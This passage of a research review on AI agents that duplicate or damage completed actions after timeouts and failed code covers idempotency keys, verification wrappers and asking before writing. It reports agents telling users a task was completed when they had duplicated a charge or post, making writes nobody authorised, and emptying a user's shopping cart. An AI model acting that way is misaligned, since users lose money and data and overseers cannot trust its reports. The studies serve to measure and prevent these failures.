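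An agent can avoid the duplicate by reporting that the outcome is uncertain or by asking someone who can see inside the service. It can also wait, if the service guarantees a limit on how long a request can stay in progress. If that limit were 120 seconds, the agent in the timeline could wait that long, allow for any delay in the list, and then check once.

Few services publish such a limit, and a guess may be too short. In a simulation with delays of 40 seconds to two hours, Li found that even a one-hour wait would have been too short in 18% of cases.

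### Why an idempotency key is enough

Li's other proposition is that a key removes the problem if the service carries out the request for each key at most once and returns the original result when the same key arrives again. If the service stops partway through a batch, it must also continue from that point when the request is repeated. The agent then only has to resend the request with the same key until it gets an answer.

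The action takes effect exactly once. Every copy of the request carries the same key, including a late original and any copy that the network delivers twice, so at most one copy takes effect. The agent keeps sending the request until the service confirms the action, so at least one copy does.

In the timeline, the agent would send its charge at 0 seconds with a key such as `march-invoice` and retry at 40 seconds with the same key. The service charges the card on the retry and stores the key with the result. When the original request arrives at 90 seconds, the service finds the stored key and doesn't charge the card again, so the agent doesn't need to work out what caused the timeout.

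Existing services only partly meet Li's conditions. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, the older version of its interface may delete keys once they are 24 hours old and then treat a repeat as a new request. An agent that resumed a stalled task two days later could therefore charge the customer again. That version also stores server errors and returns the same error to every retry, so retrying with the same key avoids a second charge but may never complete the payment. The newer version retries the failed work where it can.

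The agent also has to reuse the same key when it repeats an operation. In a small pilot for Trofimov and Novikov's study of failed code blocks, a model that supplied its own identifiers tended to generate a new one for the repeat.

A key might not have helped the agent that billed its customer twice. Stripe rejects a request that reuses a key with different details, so sending the corrected bill with the old key would have prevented the second charge. But an agent that treats the corrected bill as a new one would probably give it a new key, and the service would charge the card again. To prevent that, the key has to identify the debt, here the customer's payment for March, and stay the same when the agent rewrites the invoice.

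## How often do agents repeat or damage completed actions, and what prevents it?

The agent that billed its customer twice was a hypothetical example, but similar mistakes appear in recorded runs. Trofimov and Novikov looked for runs in which an agent's code failed after some of its writes had taken effect, then checked what the agent did next.

### Code that fails halfway

Trofimov and Novikov studied 13,988 runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of shopping, payment, email and other applications. Agents use it by writing blocks of Python code, such as the shopping script described in the previous section. In these runs, 1,897 blocks stopped with an error after at least one write. In 70.6% of these cases, the agent rewrote the code and issued the same writes again.

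A repeated write is not always harmful, so the study examined a random sample of 200 cases, half from models released before 2025 and half from newer ones. It replayed each run and saved the databases before the failed block, just after it and at the end. In 145 cases, the saved copies confirmed that part of the block had taken effect. In 143 of these, the study could determine whether the agent's next steps did harm, meaning a change that the task did not allow. Putting the wrong product in a cart did not count as harm, but buying it did.

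The agent did harm in 30 of the 143 cases, and the damage remained at the end of the run in all 30. Older models account for most of the failed blocks, so the researchers weighted the sample to reflect that. They estimate that 24.6% of such recoveries leave lasting harm (95% confidence interval 15.6% to 34.4%).

| Models | Confirmed cases | Harmful | Duplicates | Deletions | Wrong new writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
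| GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B | 56 | 17 | 15 | 1 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 77 | 11 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Five others | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 143 | 30 | 20 | 4 | 6 |

Two thirds of the harmful recoveries duplicated something, such as an item in an order. The others did damage that the first attempt had not. In three runs, gpt-oss-20b emptied a shopping cart that the user had filled before the run began. In other runs, it ordered a product that the task didn't ask for, or saved an address with the text of a message in place of the street.

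These wrong new writes may be ordinary planning mistakes that the agent would have made without the failure. Trofimov and Novikov don't claim that the failed block caused all the harm they counted. Their estimate also mostly describes older models and one application. Only 9 of the 200 sampled cases involve a model from 2026, and 136 of the 145 confirmed cases concern shopping. Two language models labelled the harm, and an author checked 60 of the labels that both models agreed on and accepted 59.

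A simple rule for catching this harm raises an alarm if the first block after a failure calls a function that has already created or added something. In tests, 91% of its alarms were correct, and it found 75% of the duplications. But it found only 41% of all harmful recoveries, and just 15% among the newer models, whose harm was more often a deletion or a wrong new write. Neither of those repeats anything, so detecting them requires comparing the final state with what the user asked for.

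### Lost replies, late requests and double deliveries

The faults in those runs were bugs in the agents' own code, and the agents could usually have found out which writes had worked. In the timeout cases described in the previous section, they may be unable to tell. Li measured how agents handle both kinds of uncertainty in LIMBO, the sandbox of six simulated services also described there, using routine tasks such as announcing a release on two platforms and then emailing a summary. Li caused a fault at a chosen write and counted everything that took effect.

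The experiments consist of 25,930 runs with nine models. The table shows how often a run produced a duplicate effect after each of four faults, for the six models Li classes as frontier and for two weaker ones.

| Fault | What the agent sees | What happened | Frontier models | Weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost reply | A timeout | The write took effect at once | 0.5% | 18% |
| Misleading error | A server error | The write took effect at once | 8% | 47% |
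| Late request | A timeout | The write takes effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it | 56% | About 70% |
| Double delivery | Success | The network delivered the request twice | 74% | 75% |

Frontier models did well in the first row because they checked whether a request had gone through before retrying it. After a timeout, they usually listed the recent posts or charges, found the one they had sent and moved on. When the request had never reached the service, they nearly always noticed and sent it again. Agents then completed the task in 99% of runs and duplicated something in 0.6%.

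The same habit of checking before retrying fails when the request takes effect late. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 published a post on LinkedIn and got a timeout. It listed the recent posts, found nothing and published again. The original post then appeared, 90 seconds after the agent had sent it, and the agent reported the task as completed. GPT-6 Astra faced the same fault but referred the problem to a simulated operator, who could see what had happened, and its post went out only once. Across all late requests, Astra duplicated the write in 25% of runs, compared with 46% to 72% for the other frontier models.

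All 123 agents that waited a minute or more before resending still created a duplicate. Nearly all of them were using services whose records update late, and they waited for the documented delay, counting from the error. For example, if a late email goes out at 90 seconds and the Sent folder runs two minutes behind, the email appears there at 210 seconds. An agent that received a timeout error at 30 seconds and then waited two minutes would check at 150 seconds and find nothing.

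A double delivery produces no error, so the agent has no reason to check. The rate hardly varies between models because it depends mainly on the service. A double delivery is harmless only if the write accepts an idempotency key or is already idempotent.

Duplicates are probably more common in everyday use than in Li's tests, because each test task ended with an instruction to do everything exactly once. Without that instruction, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% for faults that a check could resolve, and from 58% to 71% for late requests. Li also found no sign that agents take more care when a write is irreversible. After an unclear fault, they resent emails and comments without checking in 9.6% of runs and repeated reversible writes without checking in 6.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

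Users would seldom learn about the duplicates from the agent. In the main experiment, 1,279 runs produced a duplicate, and the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of them. In 80%, it also listed nothing in the final report's field for actions whose outcome it was unsure of.

Other tests with misleading errors found more duplicates. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) ran 16 models on AppWorld tasks in which one required write returned a server error, whether or not it had taken effect. The agents handled the error wrongly in 49.7% of runs, for example by resending a write without checking. Of these mishandled runs, 41.3% produced a duplicate effect, or roughly one in five of all runs. In another 51.2% of the mishandled runs, the application refused the repeat and no harm followed.

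The strongest models again handled this fault well. Claude Fable 5.1 solved 96.6% of tasks without the fault and 96.2% with it, while Claude Sonnet 5 dropped from 83.1% to 64.4%.

### When no error prompts the repeat

All of these rates come from runs in which something failed. The agent in the billing example received no error and repeated the charge only because of its own review. No published study appears to measure how often agents repeat actions for this reason. Models that review correct code often rewrite it, but nobody seems to have tested whether they also redo completed payments and messages.

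The available evidence comes from experiments that address the question only indirectly. In Li's experiments, agents produced no duplicates in runs with no fault, or in 72 runs without the "exactly once" sentence. This is reassuring about ordinary use, but the tasks did not require the agents to review their work, and the first attempt usually left nothing to correct.

In Li's reflection experiment, the harness responded to any tool error by prompting the agent to "think step by step about why it failed" and to choose the best next action. The share of runs with a duplicate rose slightly for three models, from 20% to 22% for GPT-6 Sol, from 26% to 29% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 40% to 42% for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, and stayed at 23% for Claude Opus 5.5. The prompt came only after an error, and its wording implies that the action failed, which is false when the action succeeded but the reply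 was lost.

The most direct measurement of agents repeating a successful write comes from Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. They stopped AppWorld runs in which nothing had failed, just after an agent had successfully changed a database. They then restored the database and the full, accurate history, including the service's confirmation, and had a model finish the task.

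Even so, the models often sent the same request again. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 4.6% of runs, Grok 4.6 in 6.3%, GPT-5.5 in 16.2%, GPT-5 in 31.0% and GPT-4o mini in 55.6%. In the 40 tasks where the successful write had added a new row to a database, GPT-5.5 issued a command to add an exact second copy in 11.2% of runs and Claude Sonnet 5 in 3.8%.

These rates are probably higher than they would be in an uninterrupted run. The researchers restored the database and the history but not the first agent's Python session, so its variables were lost. A model that needed one might rerun the code that created it, along with any write in the same block. Most of the models were also continuing another model's work. The counts cover requests and database commands, some of which may have had no effect. The models were finishing a task, not reviewing a completed one.

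The experiment gives clearer evidence that the written record matters. In some runs, the researchers replaced the confirmation with a message saying that the operation had failed and changed nothing, although the new row was in the database. Claude Sonnet 5 issued a command to add a second copy in 51.2% of these runs, up from 3.8%. GPT-5.5's rate rose only from 11.2% to 18.8%, which could be chance.

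The two models together also solved fewer tasks when the history reported a success that had not happened (28%) than when it correctly reported a failure (45%). Many harnesses shorten a long history or pass it to another agent. A summary that drops a confirmation could lead an agent to repeat an action, and one that records a failed step as successful could lead it to leave the action undone, even if every service worked.

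*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures unauthorised writes, not how often agents repeat or damage completed actions. It tested 11 models on 201 office tasks with email, calendar and ticket tools, and no planted faults. In 15.2% of runs, the agent made a write that the user had not authorised. For example, one task asked for a reply to a customer's complaint, and four of the models also added a comment to a linked internal ticket.

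Many of the unauthorised writes came from ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question first. On clear requests, 4.1% of successful runs still contained an unauthorised write. As with over-editing, agents can act beyond a request even when nothing fails. The benchmark can't count repeats, because it records which objects and fields the agent changed and compares that set with the permitted set. A second reply to the same customer, even with different wording, would look the same as the first and count as authorised.

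*SABER* (2026) evaluates coding agents by their actions and the state in which they leave a project's workspace. It covers whether an agent recognises unsafe requests, uses only the access it needs and preserves the project's saved state, which is different from whether it repeats a finished action.

*When to Cross the Rubicon* counted repeated actions in 30 live runs and found that agents reported tasks as completed when they had duplicated an action. According to Trofimov and Novikov, the study starts from crashes that the researchers caused, as does the other work on retries. They add that the scoring program of a widely used customer-service benchmark accepted a refund that an agent had issued twice. Agents could therefore be repeating actions during self-review in existing benchmark runs without lowering their scores.

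### Checking before a retry

Checking whether a write took effect is the protection that takes the least effort, and a harness can do it without relying on the model. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes a wrapper that sits between the agent and its tools. After an error that leaves the outcome unclear, the wrapper waits briefly and looks for the intended result. For a new customer account, it checks that the status is "active", not just that a record exists. It resends the request only if the result is missing.

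Tests of the wrapper used a small model, Gemini Flash-Lite, on two tasks with 25 runs in each condition. One task was to set up a customer account and send a single welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. The table shows the share of runs with a duplicate at increasing fault rates.

| Fault level | Customer task, no wrapper | Customer task, wrapper | Invoice task, no wrapper | Invoice task, wrapper |
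|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 0% | 32% | 0% |
| Medium | 44% | 16% | 52% | 16% |
| High | 72% | 20% | 76% | 20% |

The comparison overstates how much the wrapper would help in most real systems. The unprotected agent had instructions to retry without checking and to omit idempotency keys, which few developers would write on purpose. The wrapper also adds a key to each request, so its benefit doesn't come only from checking.

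A separate test with only the customer task suggests that retrying itself causes some of the harm. An agent that retried blindly finished the task in about 58% of runs and duplicated something in about 42%. With the wrapper, it finished in 72% and duplicated something in 28%. A version that checked but never retried finished in 80% and duplicated something in 20%, which Mansoor and colleagues consider comparable to the wrapper's results. Each retry is another request that can go wrong, so giving up after a failed check is not obviously worse than retrying.

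A wrapper like this adds little for stronger models, because they already check. Li tried the same approach on four models. Duplicates fell from 40% to 35% for the weaker MAI-Code-1.1-Flash but stayed at 23% for Claude Opus 5.5. Adding five sentences of advice to the instructions, including a warning that a timeout doesn't mean failure, reduced MAI-Code-1.1-Flash's duplicates further, from 40% to 32%, but also left Opus's rate unchanged.

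One of Li's more elaborate wrappers made GPT-6 Sol, a strong model, perform worse. It told the agent that an outcome was unknown and that the harness would verify it before any identical retry. GPT-6 Sol relied on this check and asked the human operator for help after a late request in 3% of runs instead of 12%. The check could not detect a request still on its way, and duplicates after late requests rose from 50% to 71%.

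Retrying automatically inside the client software is worse than doing nothing. Many programs repeat a failed request a few times before reporting an error. When Li copied that behaviour, the share of faulted runs that completed the task with no duplicates fell from 72% to 50%. Each lost reply led the client to repeat the action before the model received any response, so the model's habit of checking couldn't prevent the duplicate.

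Documenting the delay before each service's records update takes almost no effort. When Li removed these statements, duplicates rose from 22% to 34% in 216 matched runs. Surprisingly, frontier models duplicated writes less often on a service with no listing to check (13% of runs) than on services with an up-to-date listing (28%). Agents with a listing trusted it, while those without one usually asked the operator, who knew the answer.

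A harness can also wait before checking whether a request went through, which works if late requests finish within a short, known time. When every late request took 90 seconds, a harness that waited two minutes reached 99% success without duplicates, while one that waited one minute reached 43%. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour reached only 84%, and the average run took 50 minutes of simulated time. When services supported idempotency keys and the harness attached them, runs reached 94% in a minute and a half.

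### Idempotency keys, and who chooses them

In the standard version of LIMBO, only billing and one social network accept idempotency keys. Li changed the services so that every write that could create a duplicate accepted one, and changed nothing else. The duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4% overall, from 61% to 9% for late requests, and from 74% to 7% for double deliveries. The agents attached a key in 98% of faulted runs without special instructions. With the same model, three commercial harnesses and Li's own simple one gave nearly the same results, so the improvement doesn't depend on the harness.

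The remaining duplicates occurred when the first request had no key or the retry used a new one. After a late request, agents sent the write again with its original key 432 times, and none of these retries produced a duplicate. In 56 other cases the first attempt had no key, and 68% ended in a duplicate because the service could not link the two requests. In two cases the agent made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "retry1" to the old one, and both produced a duplicate.

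In other settings, models choose a new key far more often. Trofimov and Novikov report that the crash study found new keys in 29 of 66 recoveries. In their own pilot, gpt-oss-20b continued 17 runs after a failed block. Every write could go through a function that took an identifier and returned the stored result if that identifier was used again. There were 6 harmful recoveries without the function and 5 with it.

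One reason is that the model bypassed the function in 503 of its 823 write requests. When the researchers blocked direct writes, every request went through the function, but 7 recoveries were harmful because the model gave each write a new identifier and the function treated the repeats as new work. In another version, the researchers set the identifiers for the writes in the failed block. The function rejected three repeats because their details had changed, and each time the model picked a new identifier and continued.

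The difference from Li's result probably comes from what the agent is repeating. In LIMBO, the agent sends the same tool call again a few steps later, with the first call and its key still visible. In the pilot, the agent writes new code after a failure and has to recognise that one line does the same job as a line in the old block. The pilot also used only one small model and one prompt, so a stronger model might reuse more keys.

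If the model can't be relied on, the harness can compute the key from the content of the call, so that identical calls get the same key. Trofimov and Novikov checked which writes in the 30 harmful recoveries would have matched an earlier successful call under three definitions of "the same call", but they didn't run agents with such keys.

| | All details match | Ignoring options | Only object, quantity and amount match |
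|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful writes caught, of 132 | 100 | 104 | 118 |
| Recoveries with every harmful write caught, of 30 | 14 | 16 | 18 |
| Writes the task needed but the key would also catch | 250 | 254 | 254 |

Keys of this kind would have caught most duplicated writes, but they would not have fully prevented the harm in any of the six recoveries where the harm was a wrong new write. The strictest definition of a repeat also misses calls with small changes. In one task, gpt-oss-20b repeatedly saved the same address under new names, and only the loosest definition counted those saves as repeats. The figures are upper limits because an agent might alter the call to get around the stored result instead of accepting it.

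The last row shows the larger obstacle. Suppose an agent clears a shopping cart, the shop rejects an order, and the agent needs to add the same product again. The call matches the earlier one, so the service would return the old result and leave the cart without the product. In 30 of the confirmed cases, the key would have blocked at least one write that the task required, and in 23 of those cases there was no harm to prevent. All the affected writes were calls to two shopping-cart functions. A harness could exempt such functions, but someone would have to identify them first.

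A third option is for the harness to give each action a unique identifier and record what it has sent. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested one such system, which records each action before sending it, attaches a key that the service checks, and, after a crash, asks the service what happened. In 200 trials with crashes or replayed requests, the system produced no repeated effects, while each of three simpler versions produced 117.

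Xu then switched off the step that checks with the service what happened. There were still no duplicates, but in all 100 trials where the crash came just after the action, the system could not determine whether the action had taken place. A key prevents a second charge but does not show whether the first one went through, which a customer-service agent also needs to know.

The full system handled about one seventh as many actions per second as the simplest version. It also did not mark an action as finished without a saved record, so when Xu made the record-keeping fail, 75 of 100 trials stayed unresolved. The trials replayed 96 stored model responses, so no live agent could rewrite a request after a failure. The key depends partly on the content of the request, so it would not have stopped the second charge in the billing example.

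### Holding writes, undoing them and asking first

Another approach is to apply a block's writes only after the whole block has run without an error. If the third step fails, the first two have changed nothing, so the agent can rewrite the block and rerun it from the start. Trofimov and Novikov name two systems, one called Cordon, that bring this old database idea to agents, but their own data cannot show how well it works.

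The recorded runs suggest some limits to holding back each block's writes until the block succeeds. After a failure, agents repeated writes from earlier blocks as well as from the failed one. The harness would already have released those earlier writes because their blocks had succeeded. Holding writes also wouldn't prevent a wrong order in a block that runs without errors. And some blocks need the result of an early write to carry out a later one, such as the number of a new address to place an order, so the harness would have to simulate the first write or let it through.

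Compensating actions, such as refunds, can be used with services that don't accept idempotency keys. They require the agent or harness to know which writes took effect, which is often unknown after a failure. A careless compensating action can do more harm than the duplicate. For example, an agent might clear a shopping cart to undo a half-finished order and also remove items the user had already put there. Trofimov and Novikov argue for limiting what a recovery may change. They found four harmful recoveries that deleted something the user already had. An idempotency key computed from the strictest definition of a repeat would not have fully prevented any of them.

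Of these approaches, only asking a person first has measured results in runs without a fault. *Task Success Is Not Enough* tested telling agents to stop and ask before any write that would reach someone outside the organisation or change something the user hadn't named. On 115 tasks, the share of runs with an unauthorised write fell from 18.3% to 5.2% for GPT-5.4, from 25.2% to 12.2% for Kimi K2.5 and from 24.3% to 7.0% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Task completion also fell by 13 to 17 percentage points, partly because nobody in the experiment answered the agents' questions.

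Asking the agents to list their planned writes before making them lowered task completion by less, 2 to 7 points, but it clearly reduced unauthorised writes only for Qwen. Neither test counted duplicates. Still, an agent that had to ask before charging a card would have shown someone a second $400 charge for March when the first was already paid.
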